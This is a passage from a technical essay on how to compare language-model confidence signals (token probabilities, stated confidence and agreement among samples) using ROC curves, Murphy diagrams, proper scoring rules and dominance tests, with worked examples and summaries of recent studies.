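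All these results rank the information behind the choices, not how much an outsider can learn about correctness from the randomness or the confidence. Suppose a steady model is 80% sure of every answer, while an uneven model is certain of half its answers and 50% sure of the rest. Both are calibrated, so the steady model gets 80% right and the uneven one 75%. The steady model has the higher average confidence and the higher payoff for correctness. But its confidence never varies, and the museum editor, who loses 4 on an error, gets 0.8 − 4 × 0.2 = 0 from accepting everything. With the uneven model, the editor accepts only the certain answers and gets 0.5 per question.

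### What temperature does

Suppose a model chooses between two answers, and the more likely answer's logit is higher by 2 on some questions and by 0.5 on others. A user draws five samples.

| Logit gap | Temperature | Probability of the favourite | All five samples are the favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.881 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.622 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.9997 | 0.998 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.881 | 0.53 |

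The log-odds are 2 and 0.5 at temperature 1, and 8 and 2 at temperature 0.25. Multiplying each by its temperature recovers the gaps, so changing the temperature only relabels this signal.

The information lost by sampling, by contrast, depends on the temperature. Suppose the two gaps are equally common, and the favourite is right 90% of the time when the gap is 2 and 60% of the time when it is 0.5. Suppose also that correctness is related to the samples only through the gap, and that the user records only whether all five samples are the favourite.

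| What the user sees | Higher posterior | Lower posterior |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds at either temperature | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Whether all five agree, temperature 1 | 0.855 | 0.702 |
| Whether all five agree, temperature 0.25 | 0.796 | 0.601 |

The log-odds dominate both sampled signals because their range of posteriors contains the other two ranges, but neither sampled signal dominates the other. Five agreeing answers at temperature 1 are enough to meet the museum editor's threshold of 0.8, but five at temperature 0.25 are not. A user with a threshold of 0.65 would prefer temperature 0.25, where a single dissenting sample is a strong sign that the answer may be wrong.

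At temperature zero the samples always agree, so their agreement contains no information. Huang and colleagues make a similar point about experts who vote on whether to buy a stock. A perfectly rational expert votes to sell whether the expected payoff from buying is −0.2 or −1. An expert with λ = 2.5 votes to buy 27% of the time in the first case and 0.7% in the second, so the votes of several such experts help distinguish the two cases. They also gave GPT-4o-mini 500 multiple-choice maths questions. Single answers were most accurate at temperature zero, but votes over three or five answers were more accurate at higher temperatures. That result concerns the accuracy of the vote, not how well the vote share indicates whether the answer is correct.

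With more than two options, changing the temperature can also change how top answers rank by probability. Suppose one top answer has a single rival that trails by 1 logit, and another has two rivals that each trail by 1.5. Their probabilities are 0.73 and 0.69 at temperature 1 but 0.982 and 0.995 at temperature 0.25, so their order reverses. The log-probabilities of every option are enough to convert between the two temperatures, but the top one alone is not.

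### What training does

Temperature rescales a model's logits after training has set them. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the model predicts the next token of existing text, and its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual token. If 70% of the texts continue with A and 30% with B, the average penalty for giving A a probability p is

−0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p)

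If 70% of writers use a continuation and the model gives it probability p, the model's expected log loss is lowest at p = 0.7, where it is 0.61. At p = 0.9 it is 0.76. The model therefore does best by matching how often people write each continuation, whether or not it is true. *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) cites a finding that language models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because writers seldom mention that a banana is yellow.

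Later stages often use rewards. A typical objective adds up the expected reward and subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

Σ p(y) r(y) − β Σ p(y) log [p(y)/p₀(y)]

Here r(y) is the reward for answer y, p₀ is the starting model's probability, and β sets the size of the penalty. At the optimum, a small shift of probability from one answer to another can't raise the total, so r(y) − β log [p(y)/p₀(y)] must be the same for every answer. Solving for p gives

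p(y) = p₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. *EXACT* (2026) has the full derivation and credits the result to Rafailov and colleagues (2023). The formula has the same shape as Matějka and McKay's, with the starting model in place of P₀. According to *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026), it covers rewards for correctness as well as for human preference, though practical training methods only approximate the objective.

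For two answers, training adds the difference in reward, divided by β, to the starting log-odds. Suppose right answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, so an answer's average reward is its chance of being right. With β = 0.1, two questions might turn out like this:

| Chances of the two options | Starting log-odds | Added by training | Final log-odds | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0.982 |
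| 0.6 and 0.4 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 0.993 |

Both final probabilities are far too high and in the wrong order. The answer with a 60% chance of being right gets a higher token probability than the one with a 70% chance, because the starting model already favoured it. Recalibration can correct the level at each score, but nobody can recover the reward's contribution from the final log-odds alone.

Someone with access to both models could subtract the starting model's log-odds from the trained model's and multiply by β. This gives 0.4 and 0.2, the exact differences in the chance of being right. In this idealised case, the two models' log-odds together dominate the trained model's log-odds alone.

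The final probabilities stay in the right order if the starting log-odds already rise with the chance of being right. If the starting model had been calibrated, the final probabilities would have been 0.992 for the 70% answer and 0.917 for the 60% one, which are overconfident but correctly ordered. A smaller penalty can also preserve the order, because it reduces the starting model's influence. With the original starting model and β = 0.01, the final log-odds would be 40 and 23, but both probabilities would be within a billionth of 1, and an interface that rounds them would return the same number for each.

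If the reward comes from human ratings, the added term reflects what raters liked. Training can set such preferences directly. Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned an open model towards chosen levels of risk aversion, and its choices between portfolios closely matched those levels.

### Tests of logit behaviour

Luce's axiom holds automatically for the tokens in a single softmax, since the ratio of two probabilities depends only on their two logits. It may not hold when the list of options changes, because a new option changes the prompt and may change every logit, so this has to be tested. If the existing logits stayed fixed, listing the same answer twice would inflate its total probability. In the earlier list of four presidents, Jefferson had a probability of 0.60. Adding "T. Jefferson" as a fifth option with the same logit would give each version 0.375, raising Jefferson's total to 0.75 with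 no new evidence.

Buchanan and Foster asked twelve models to choose between investments with different returns and risks, answering with a single letter. The models almost always preferred an investment with a higher return and lower risk, and their rankings of three investments were almost always consistent. But the odds of choosing one investment over another changed when a third, worse than both, was added, or when an investment was moved to a different place in the list. The rankings were therefore fairly stable but the strength of preference was not, which is discouraging for token scores because they depend on that strength.

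Huang and colleagues found choices closer to the logit pattern. They told GPT-4o-mini the colour of a ball from one of two boxes and asked which box it came from, in 400 scenarios with 20 repetitions each. The model chose a box more often when its posterior probability was higher. A logit curve fitted the choices, with λ near infinity at temperature 0, 13.25 at temperature 0.5 and 8.93 at temperature 1. If temperature only divided a fixed set of logits proportional to expected payoff, halving it from 1 to 0.5 would have doubled λ to 17.86. The smaller increase suggests that the logits were not exactly proportional to expected payoff.

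A fitted λ can also be hard to interpret. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) had seven models play games that included a bluffing game. In that game, a fixed bluffing rate for each model predicted its later choices at least as well as quantal response did. They also point out that λ depends on the scale of the payoffs and on the sampling temperature. In the first version of their study, λ for two models mostly reflected a default move that the software inserted whenever a model returned an empty reply.

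The spread of a model's choices can be misleading even when the averages look right. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) tested six models on a game in which one player, Row, wins more by matching the opponent's choice and the other wins more by not matching. In the theoretical equilibrium, Row picks each action half the time, even if one of Row's prizes goes up. When Foster raised one prize to eight times the base amount, the models reasoned before answering and picked the action that could win it in 95% to 99.7% of replies. People had picked it 96% of the time in an earlier experiment. The shift toward the higher-paying action is at least in the direction that quantal response predicts.

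But the pattern did not hold when the prize was twice the base amount, where neither action has an advantage against an opponent who mixes evenly. A logit chooser with no preference would pick each action about half the time on every prompt, whereas Gemma 4 picked whichever action was listed first in all 1,440 replies. Each action's overall share was one half only because Foster had listed each one first equally often. Resampling one of those prompts would have produced the same choice every time, even though the payoffs favored neither action.

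Foster also told the models to choose between two letters with stated probabilities, such as a quarter and three quarters. None did so reliably unless it could call a random-number generator. So the spread of a model's answers can differ from the right probability even when the prompt states it.

### Token probabilities as credences

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, such as 70% confidence that Jefferson was the third president. Researchers often treat a model's token probabilities as its credences, but philosophers and computer scientists have challenged this.

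Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, argue that researchers who attribute credences to models generally mean it literally. They think it plausible that models have credences but find the evidence inconclusive. For instance, probes can predict from a model's hidden states whether a statement is true, but that doesn't show that the model represents a degree of belief in it.

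Even if models have credences, token probabilities may not measure them. Getting from the probabilities of tokens to a credence in a proposition requires a rule, and Keeling and Street consider three. The simplest equates the model's credence with the probability of "Yes" when someone asks whether the proposition is true, which leaves out "yes", "sure" and "absolutely". The second adds up the probabilities of all such answers, but irrelevant words such as "triangle" also get some probability, so the yes and no totals don't sum to one. The third divides the yes total by the combined total for yes and no, much as P(True) does with its two letters. This fixes the sum but ignores "probably" and "unsure", which also express attitudes to the proposition. There is no obvious way to combine a 70% probability of "Yes" with a 12% probability of "probably". Rewording the question can also change the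 result.

They object to sampling because the user's settings influence the spread of answers, whereas a credence should belong to the model. They allow that temperature 1, with no tokens excluded, may be a non-arbitrary choice because it matches training, but they still see no explanation of why the resulting frequencies should reveal a credence. Stated confidence has a similar problem, since the written number is also sampled.

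Wagner and Abend object to token probabilities for a different reason. If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, a model that has to predict the next toss will be right most often by always answering "heads", which gives that answer a token probability of 1. The chance that the answer is right is still 70%, and the two numbers need not match. They therefore regard much of what researchers call overconfidence as a category error. They recommend asking the model for the probability instead, because a model that aims at accuracy should then report 70%. They concede that models' stated probabilities are often poorly calibrated, but they attribute this to flaws in the models' knowledge and reasoning, which better training could improve.

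Stated forecasts can also be incoherent. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked models for the probabilities of related events constructed from stock returns. They then calculated the largest profit that someone could guarantee by betting against those probabilities, which is zero if the probabilities are coherent. For example, if a model gives a 60% chance that a share will rise and a 50% chance that it won't, a bettor can sell it a bet on each outcome that pays 1, collect 1.10 in total, and pay out exactly 1. Andrews and Sarkar found substantial incoherence, and irrelevant details in the prompt could make it ten times worse.

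Wagner and Abend give a good reason not to read a token probability as the chance that an answer is right, but they don't show that token probabilities contain less information than stated ones. If a model gives its answers log-odds of 4 and 2 when their chances of being right are 70% and 60%, anyone with enough graded answers can recover both chances. A user also doesn't have to decide whether the model has beliefs. Keeling and Street quote a warning from Lin, Hilton and Evans that a model could be calibrated just by imitating a calibrated person. That matters for judging whether the model is honest, but the editor can rely on the imitation just as well.

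## Testing for dominance on graded answers

Neither the way a model produces its signals nor a theory of choice settles how its token probabilities compare with its stated confidence. That takes data. Once the answers, the questions and the grading rule are fixed, the test has five steps:

1. Grade each answer as right or wrong, and record every signal for it.
2. Split the questions at random into two halves, keeping related questions in the same half.
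3. On the first half, recalibrate each signal.
4. On the second half, draw each signal's ROC curve, bridging any dents, and its Murphy diagram, which plots expected loss at each acceptance threshold.
5. Resample the second half many times to see how far chance alone could move the difference between two curves, at all thresholds together.

The split prevents a signal from looking more informative than it is because its recalibration fitted noise. A token score may take a different value for every answer. Recalibrating it value by value and testing it on the same answers would give every right answer a score of 1 and every wrong answer a score of 0, so the token score would look perfect. A signal with only two values can fit much less noise, so a comparison on those same answers would favour the token score.

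For a signal with a few readings, the observed frequency of correct answers at each reading is a good enough estimate of the chance of being right. For a fine-grained score, the usual method is isotonic regression, which assumes that a higher score never means a lower chance of being right. It sorts the answers by score and merges neighbouring groups wherever the higher-scoring group is right less often. If answers at 70% are right 55% of the time and equally many answers at 80% are right 45% of the time, both groups get an estimate of 50%.

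Forecasters also run isotonic regression on the data they are evaluating. Loveday, Taggart and Khanarmuei (2024), in *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts*, do this to diagnose thunderstorm forecasts, but they note that a recalibration meant for use needs independent data. The same problem affects the ROC curve in step 4. Dimitriadis and colleagues note that real curves almost always have small dents. Bridging these dents fits the curve to the second half, which again makes fine-grained scores look better than they are. The Murphy diagram needs no further fitting, so it is the better basis for the test.

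### A thousand graded answers

Suppose the second half contains 600 right answers and 400 wrong ones and, to keep the arithmetic simple, that the first half gave the same frequencies.

| Signal | Reading | Right | Wrong | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token score | high | 300 | 60 | 0.833 |
| | middle | 210 | 140 | 0.600 |
| | low | 90 | 200 | 0.310 |
| Stated confidence | 95% | 420 | 180 | 0.700 |
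| | 80% | 120 | 120 | 0.500 |
| | 60% | 60 | 100 | 0.375 |
| Ten samples | unanimous | 200 | 20 | 0.909 |
| | mixed | 400 | 380 | 0.513 |

The AUROCs are 0.736 for the token score, 0.635 for stated confidence and 0.642 for the samples. The last two signals have nearly equal AUROCs but relate to the token score quite differently.

The stated-confidence curve has corners at (0.45, 0.70) and (0.75, 0.90). When accepting the same shares of wrong answers, 45% and 75%, a user of the token score accepts 80% and 92.5% of right answers. The token score's curve is therefore above the stated-confidence curve at both corners and, because it is concave, nowhere below it. In this table, the token score dominates stated confidence.

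A garbling confirms this. Someone who sees only the token score can imitate stated confidence by reporting numbers with these probabilities:

| Token score | Report 95% | Report 80% | Report 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| high | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| middle | 0.449 | 0.449 | 0.102 |
| low | 0.286 | 0.286 | 0.429 |

The number of right answers reported at 95% is then 300 + 0.449 × 210 + 0.286 × 90 = 420, and the number of wrong ones is 60 + 0.449 × 140 + 0.286 × 200 = 180. The other two columns also match. (The exact fractions are 22/49 and 5/49 in the middle row, and 2/7 and 3/7 in the bottom one.)

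The samples are unanimous on a third of the right answers and only 5% of the wrong ones. A cutoff that accepts 5% of the wrong answers accepts 17% of the right ones if it is set on the token score, and 8% if it is set on stated confidence. But a user who wants more than the unanimous answers has to choose at random among the rest, so the samples' curve falls below the token score's curve once 11% of wrong answers are accepted, and below the stated-confidence curve at 35%.

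### Expected loss at each threshold

The Murphy diagram shows which users are on each side of a crossing. For a user with acceptance threshold t, it charges t for accepting a wrong answer and 1 − t for rejecting a right one:

L(t) = t × (share of answers wrong and accepted) + (1 − t) × (share right and rejected)

This is the user's shortfall compared with someone who knows which answers are right. Dividing it by 1 − t converts it to the units used so far, where accepting a right answer gains 1. For the museum editor, with t = 0.8, the charges of 0.8 and 0.2 become 4 and 1, as before.

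| Threshold | Token score | Stated confidence | Ten samples | Stated confidence at face value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.134 | 0.156 | 0.160 | 0.160 |
| 0.50 | 0.145 | 0.180 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 0.65 | 0.144 | 0.180 | 0.153 | 0.216 |
| 0.80 | 0.108 | 0.120 | 0.096 | 0.180 |
| 0.90 | 0.060 | 0.060 | 0.058 | 0.180 |

The first three columns use recalibrated readings. The token score never has a higher loss than stated confidence. The samples have a higher loss than the token score up to a threshold of 0.714, and a lower loss for most users with stricter thresholds. The pub quiz writer, whose threshold is 0.5, should therefore use the token score, and the editor should use the samples. Over the thousand answers, the editor earns 200 − 4 × 20 = 120 from the unanimous answers and 60 from those with a high token score. The editor earns nothing with stated confidence, because even answers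 given with 95% confidence are right only 70% of the time.

The table shows five thresholds, but a complete check takes only six points. Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015) prove in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* that, for any finite set of forecasts, comparing losses at the forecast values is enough. Stated confidence and the token score have six posteriors between them, ranging from 0.310 to 0.833. At these points, in increasing order, the token score's advantage is 0, 0.019, 0.035, 0.024, 0.048 and 0. The difference is linear between neighbouring points, so it is never negative.

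### Why the diagram covers every proper scoring rule

A scoring rule assigns a penalty to a stated probability once the outcome is known. It is proper if forecasters minimise their expected penalty by stating what they believe. The Brier and logarithmic scores are both proper, but they can rank two forecasts differently, so researchers have to choose which rule to use.

Every proper scoring rule for a yes-or-no outcome is a weighted average of the threshold losses in the Murphy diagram, up to technical conditions that don't matter in practice. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally. Suppose a wrong answer has a stated probability of x. Every user with a threshold below x accepts it and pays t. With a constant weight of 2, the total is

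∫ 2t dt from 0 to x = x²

If the answer is right, every user with a threshold above x rejects it and pays 1 − t, and the total is

∫ 2(1 − t) dt from x to 1 = (1 − x)²

These are the two Brier penalties, so the area under the Murphy curve is half the average Brier score. The logarithmic score weights each threshold t by 1/(t(1 − t)), which is 4 at t = 0.5 and 101 at t = 0.99, so it depends heavily on users with extreme thresholds.

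If one signal's loss is no higher than another's at every threshold, it is also no higher under any non-negative weighting of the thresholds, and so under every proper scoring rule. The reverse also holds, since a rule can put all its weight on one threshold. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) and *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) use the same reduction to compare signals in Blackwell's sense. Both use V-shaped scoring rules, where the position of the kink corresponds to the user's threshold.

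### With and without recalibration

After recalibration, the Murphy diagram and the concave ROC curve contain the same information, provided one also knows the share of right answers. In the example, a user who accepts a share H of right answers and a share F of wrong ones has the loss

L(t) = 0.4 × t × F + 0.6 × (1 − t) × (1 − H)

Each corner of the ROC curve therefore becomes a straight segment of the Murphy curve, and each straight segment of the ROC curve becomes a kink. The token score's corner at (0.15, 0.50) gives the line 0.3 − 0.24t, which applies to users with thresholds between 0.600 and 0.833.

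Without recalibration, the Murphy curve also penalises miscalibration, which does not affect the ROC curve. An editor who trusts the stated confidences accepts the 600 answers at 95%, checks all those at 80%, and ends up with 420 − 4 × 180 = −300.

Dimitriadis and colleagues separate miscalibration from informativeness by splitting an average score into three parts:

average score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

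Uncertainty is the score from giving every answer the same probability, equal to the overall share of correct answers. Discrimination is the improvement on that score from using the recalibrated signal, and miscalibration is the extra penalty from using the signal's original values instead. For stated confidence in the example, the Brier score is 0.067 − 0.017 + 0.240 = 0.291 (the terms are rounded). The model's stated confidence contains some information, but taken at face value it scores worse than assigning 60% to every answer.

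Miscalibration can also hide one forecast's dominance over another. In the solar-flare data of Dimitriadis and colleagues, the raw Murphy curves for forecasts from Trinity College Dublin and the Korean Space Weather Agency cross. The Dublin forecast has the lower loss at thresholds up to about 0.30, and the Korean one does above 0.50. But Dublin's concave ROC curve is above the Korean one. Dublin's forecast was more informative but badly calibrated, so a user who could recalibrate it should have preferred it at every threshold. The recalibrated Murphy diagram is therefore the right one for testing Blackwell dominance, although someone who has to use the forecasts without recalibrating them needs the raw one.

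### Ties and how to draw a line through them

Another problem with stated confidence is that models use very few numbers. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, asked Qwen3-32B, an open model, to label 872 film-review excerpts as positive or negative and state its confidence. It used only eight confidence values, and stated exactly 95% for more than half of its answers. Rejecting the least confident 23.6% of answers left an accuracy of 97.9%. A user who wanted 98% accuracy had to use the next cut-off, which rejected 39.7%.

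The researchers compared five signals by the area under the accuracy-rejection curve, which plots the accuracy of the remaining answers as the user rejects more of the least confident ones. A signal with few values gives only a few points on this curve, and someone has to decide how to join them. Much existing software uses straight lines. The alternative is steps, which hold accuracy at its last value until the next cut-off. The choice reversed the rankings for Qwen3-32B, averaged over four datasets:

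| Signal | Area with straight lines | Area with steps |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among four samples | 0.808 (1st) | 0.683 (5th) |
| Stated confidence | 0.758 (2nd) | 0.713 (4th) |
| Stated confidence, after listing two guesses | 0.757 (3rd) | 0.731 (2nd) |
| Stated confidence, averaged over four samples | 0.741 (4th) | 0.734 (1st) |
| Token probability of the label | 0.723 (5th) | 0.723 (3rd) |

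The methods used different prompts and different ways of choosing the label, so neither column cleanly ranks signals for the same answers. But the drawing rule alone causes the reversal.

Part of the reason is a convention that accuracy is 1 once the user has rejected everything. In the thousand-answer example, 70% of the 600 answers with a stated confidence of 95% are right, and stated confidence can't separate the right ones from the wrong ones. Yet a straight line from 0.70 to 1 gives the signal an average accuracy of 0.85 over that stretch. Switching from straight lines to steps also reverses the ranking of the ten samples and the token score in this example. With straight lines, their areas are 0.799 and 0.793, and with steps they are 0.668 and 0.725.

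Merdjanovska and colleagues recommend drawing ties as steps. That is right for a user who can only move a cut-off, but it understates a signal's value to a user who can reject a random part of a tied group. For the second user, the areas are 0.732 for the samples and 0.756 for the token score. The straight segments of an ROC curve already allow for such random choices. The Murphy diagram needs no drawing rule, because each user accepts or rejects the whole tied group.

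With access to log-probabilities, a user can also break the ties. Merdjanovska and colleagues replace each written digit by an average over all ten digits, weighted by the probability the model gave to each:

confidence = Σ 10d × P(tens digit = d) + Σ d × P(units digit = d)

If the model writes "95" after giving the first digit a 0.8 probability of being 9 and a 0.2 probability of being 7, and is certain of the 5, the confidence becomes 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 70 + 5 = 91%. The formula ignores how the second digit depends on the first, because an interface normally returns probabilities only for the number the model wrote.

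This raised the number of distinct values from at most 12 per dataset to at least 630. The area with steps rose from 0.713 to 0.736, and AUROC from 0.661 to 0.670. On the film reviews, rejecting 28.1% of answers was enough for 98% accuracy. AUROC rose only slightly, so much of the benefit probably came from a finer choice of cut-offs. The average does not necessarily dominate the written number, as the full distribution does, because very different distributions can have the same average.

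### Estimating the chance variation

Another thousand answers from the same model would give slightly different curves, and the bootstrap estimates how different. It draws a thousand answers at random from the second half, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. Each answer keeps its grade and all its signals, because two signals for the same answer tend to vary together. The program computes the difference between the two Murphy curves for the new set and repeats the process several thousand times.

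When several questions concern the same document, the model may get them all right or all wrong, so resampling them separately makes the estimates look too precise. The program should resample whole documents instead. Loveday and colleagues similarly resample weather data in blocks of neighbouring places and days.

A 95% interval at each threshold is also not enough, because with many thresholds the chance that at least one interval wrongly excludes zero is well above 5%. To build a band that covers the whole curve, the program records each resample's largest deviation from the original difference at any threshold, measured in standard errors. The 95th percentile of these maxima sets the width of the band.

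A formula can give the standard errors for the example. The table below shows the editor-style payoff per answer, where accepting a right answer gains 1, with the recalibration treated as fixed.

| Threshold | Gain from using the samples instead of the token score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −0.110 | 0.017 |
| 0.80 | +0.060 | 0.038 |
| 0.85 | +0.087 | 0.029 |
| 0.90 | +0.020 | 0.043 |

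The row for 0.80 assumes that the two signals vary independently among right answers and among wrong ones. The other rows don't need this assumption, because in each of them a user of one of the signals either accepts all the answers or rejects them all.

### Crossing and dominance need different evidence

To show that two curves cross, we only need one threshold where the first signal is clearly better and another where the second is. If the four thresholds in the table were chosen in advance, a simple correction for making four comparisons requires a difference of 2.5 standard errors. The token score is better at 0.50 by more than six standard errors, and the samples are better at 0.85 by three. The thousand answers are therefore enough to show that neither signal dominates the other, but not that the editor should prefer the samples, because the difference at 0.80 is only 1.6 standard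 errors.

Crossings are common. Ehm and colleagues compared ten forecasters on 21 events, using artificial data modelled on a real forecasting survey, and found dominance in only three of the 45 pairs. *Murphy Diagrams* (2017), which applies the method to forecasts of financial risk, acknowledges that a lack of dominance is unwelcome to someone who has to pick one forecast. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* regards it as the correct conclusion, because which signal is better then depends on the decision.

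Dominance is harder to establish because it must hold at every threshold. Ehm and colleagues compared two sets of U.S. recession forecasts over 186 quarters, one from professional forecasters and one from a statistical model based on interest rates. The professionals had lower loss at every threshold, but the confidence bands for the difference in loss excluded zero only at low thresholds.

One approach is to assume dominance and look for evidence against it. Ehm and Krüger (2017), in *Forecast dominance testing via sign randomization*, measure the largest amount by which the supposedly better forecast loses at any threshold. To judge whether that loss is too large to be due to chance, they randomly swap the two forecasts in about half of the cases, recompute the largest loss, and repeat. The method needs few assumptions about the data, but its validity as a one-sided test depends on an inequality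 they state as a conjecture. If the test rejects dominance in both directions, the curves cross.

The test may fail to reject dominance only because there is too little data. In *Generic Conditions for Forecast Dominance*, Krüger and Ziegel (2019) used a bootstrap test to compare professional forecasts of current-quarter US inflation with a simple average of recent values. The p-value was 0.91 for the hypothesis that the professionals dominate and 0.44 for the hypothesis that the simple average does, so the data are consistent with either ranking. They also compared two stock-volatility forecasts over 3,580 days. There the test rejected dominance in one direction, with a p-value below 0.01, but not in the other, where the p-value was 1. This supports dominance in the second direction but doesn't prove it.

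*Testing for Restricted Stochastic Dominance* (Davidson and Duclos, 2006) starts from the opposite assumption, that there is no dominance. Rejecting that assumption leaves dominance as the only possibility. The test, designed for comparing income distributions, divides the difference at each point by its standard error and takes the smallest result, which must exceed 1.64 to reject at the 5% level. It needs no correction for the number of comparisons, because every one of them has to succeed.

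Such a test can never succeed over the full range of thresholds. In the example, a user with a threshold below 0.310 accepts everything with either the token score or stated confidence, and a user with a threshold above 0.833 rejects everything. Neither signal helps these users, so the difference between the signals is zero, and no amount of data can make it significantly positive. Davidson and Duclos therefore look for the widest range over which the test succeeds. Here that range is about 0.36 to 0.80, however the two signals vary together. The editor's threshold is right at the edge of this range, where the token score's advantage of 0.060 per answer is 1.69 standard errors.

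### Why strict thresholds need the most data

A user with a threshold of 0.9 loses 9 on every error, and one with a threshold of 0.99 loses 99. A signal is useful to such users only if it picks out a group of answers with very few errors, so its measured value depends on a very small number of errors.

In the example, a user with a threshold of 0.9 who accepts the unanimous answers earns 200 − 9 × 20 = 20 over the thousand answers. The token score and stated confidence earn nothing at this threshold, but the samples' lead over them could be due to chance. If 23 of the wrong answers had been unanimous instead of 20, the user would have lost 7, and such a count typically varies by four or five by chance alone. The second half would need about 17,500 answers for a gain of this size per answer to reach 1.96 standard errors, whereas a thousand were enough for the same test to be decisive at a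 threshold of 0.5.

This is easy to overlook in the Murphy diagram, which scales down the losses of strict users. At a threshold of 0.9, the curves for the samples and the token score are only 0.002 apart, but the user's payoff differs by ten times as much.

Davidson and Duclos show that the extremes of a sample provide little evidence of dominance. At the lowest observed income, the difference between two distributions depends on a single person and is about one standard error, however large the sample is. Their test is also conservative in small samples. In simulations of a borderline case without dominance, the test was set to find dominance wrongly at most 5% of the time. It did so in 4.4% of trials when the larger sample had 4,096 observations and in 0.4% when it had 32.

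A strict user who requires more than 99% accuracy needs 299 answers from a group, all correct, to show with 95% confidence that the group meets that standard. If 22% of answers are unanimous, as in the example, getting 299 unanimous ones means grading about 1,360 answers in total. If any of the 299 is wrong, the user needs more.

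## What published comparisons of the three signals show

Early studies disagreed about which signal was best. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian et al., 2023) favoured stated confidence for models trained on human feedback. *Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?* (Ni et al., 2024) favoured token probabilities, including for less common questions. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong et al., 2024) favoured agreement among samples.

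These findings may not contradict each other. The studies used different models and questions, and Tian and colleagues mainly compared calibration, which a user can improve without learning anything new about an answer. Comparisons from 2026 are detailed enough to separate some of these explanations.

### The same answers rated three ways

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) compared token scores with stated confidence on fixed answers. Four models answered multiple-choice questions without writing out their reasoning. The questions came from SimpleQA, whose short factual questions were converted to four options each, and MMLU-Pro, which has harder science questions with ten options.

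The token score was the softmax probability of the chosen option, with the temperature fitted on separate questions. The fitted temperatures ranged from 3.4 to 7.8, so the raw probabilities were far too extreme. In separate calls, Kumaran showed each model its own answer and asked for one of ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", or for a number from 0 to 100. The table gives the AUROCs for correctness.

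| Questions | Model | Option probability | Stated phrase | Stated number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | Gemma 3 27B | 0.623 | 0.560 | 0.555 |
| | Gemma 4 31B | 0.660 | 0.533 | 0.507 |
| | GPT-4o | 0.742 | 0.587 | 0.606 |
| | Qwen 3 235B | 0.734 | 0.557 | 0.629 |
| MMLU-Pro | Gemma 3 27B | 0.671 | 0.597 | 0.507 |
| | Gemma 4 31B | 0.800 | 0.637 | 0.502 |
| | GPT-4o | 0.728 | 0.615 | 0.552 |
| | Qwen 3 235B | 0.714 | 0.645 | 0.675 |

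The option probability has the highest AUROC in every row, although its small lead for Qwen 3 on MMLU-Pro could be due to chance. This is good evidence that stated confidence doesn't dominate the option probability in these models, but it doesn't establish whether the option probability dominates stated confidence.

The rows for GPT-4o and Qwen 3 allow the cleanest comparison because all three signals cover the same number of answers. Gemma 4 gave a usable confidence number for only 296 of its 500 MMLU-Pro answers, and 292 of those numbers were 100. Answers with a usable number were right 60% of the time, and the others about 34% of the time, by subtraction. If the missing numbers were due to the model's replies and not the software, a user could learn more from whether Gemma 4 gave a number (an AUROC of about 0.63) than from the number itself.

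Kumaran also used regressions to test whether stated confidence helps predict correctness beyond what the option probability already predicts. For each language model and question set, a logistic regression predicted correctness from all three signals. The measure of fit was McFadden's R², which is 1 minus the ratio of the regression's log-likelihood to that of a regression with no signals. A signal's unique share is the fraction of R² lost when that signal is left out. The option probability's unique share was between 42% and 87%, while the median for the stated signals was about 2%.

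The unique shares from the regressions bear more directly on dominance than AUROC does. Stated confidence is a garbling of the option probability if it adds no information about correctness once the option probability is known. GPT-4o came close to this on SimpleQA, where the option probability had a unique share of 82% and each stated signal had 0.2%. On MMLU-Pro, the stated phrase had a unique share of 13% for Gemma 3 and 11% for Qwen 3. The option probability could still dominate there, because dominance compares having one signal alone with having the other alone, but the regressions do not support that conclusion.

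### Confidence and the decision to stand by an answer

In a later step, Kumaran showed each model its answer again and asked whether to give it to a user or abstain. Stated confidence predicted this decision better than it predicted correctness. For Qwen 3 on SimpleQA, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.88 for abstention and 0.63 for correctness, compared with 0.67 and 0.73 for the option probability.

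Stated confidence predicted the model's decision to answer or abstain better than it predicted correctness, with an AUROC 0.16 higher on average over 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and format. For the option probability, the average difference over 23 combinations was indistinguishable from zero. The main prompt urged caution. Under a neutral prompt, GPT-4o abstained on 35% of SimpleQA questions instead of 72%, but the pattern was the same.

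A noisy estimate of correctness could produce such a gap if the model abstained whenever the estimate fell below a cut-off. To test this, Kumaran fitted a straight line predicting stated confidence from the option probability and examined the residuals. For the stated phrase, the residuals had a median AUROC of 0.64 for abstention and 0.49 for correctness. Kumaran concludes that stated confidence includes a readiness to commit that is separate from evidence about the answer, and takes the several cases where the AUROC for correctness was below 0.5 as especially strong evidence for this.

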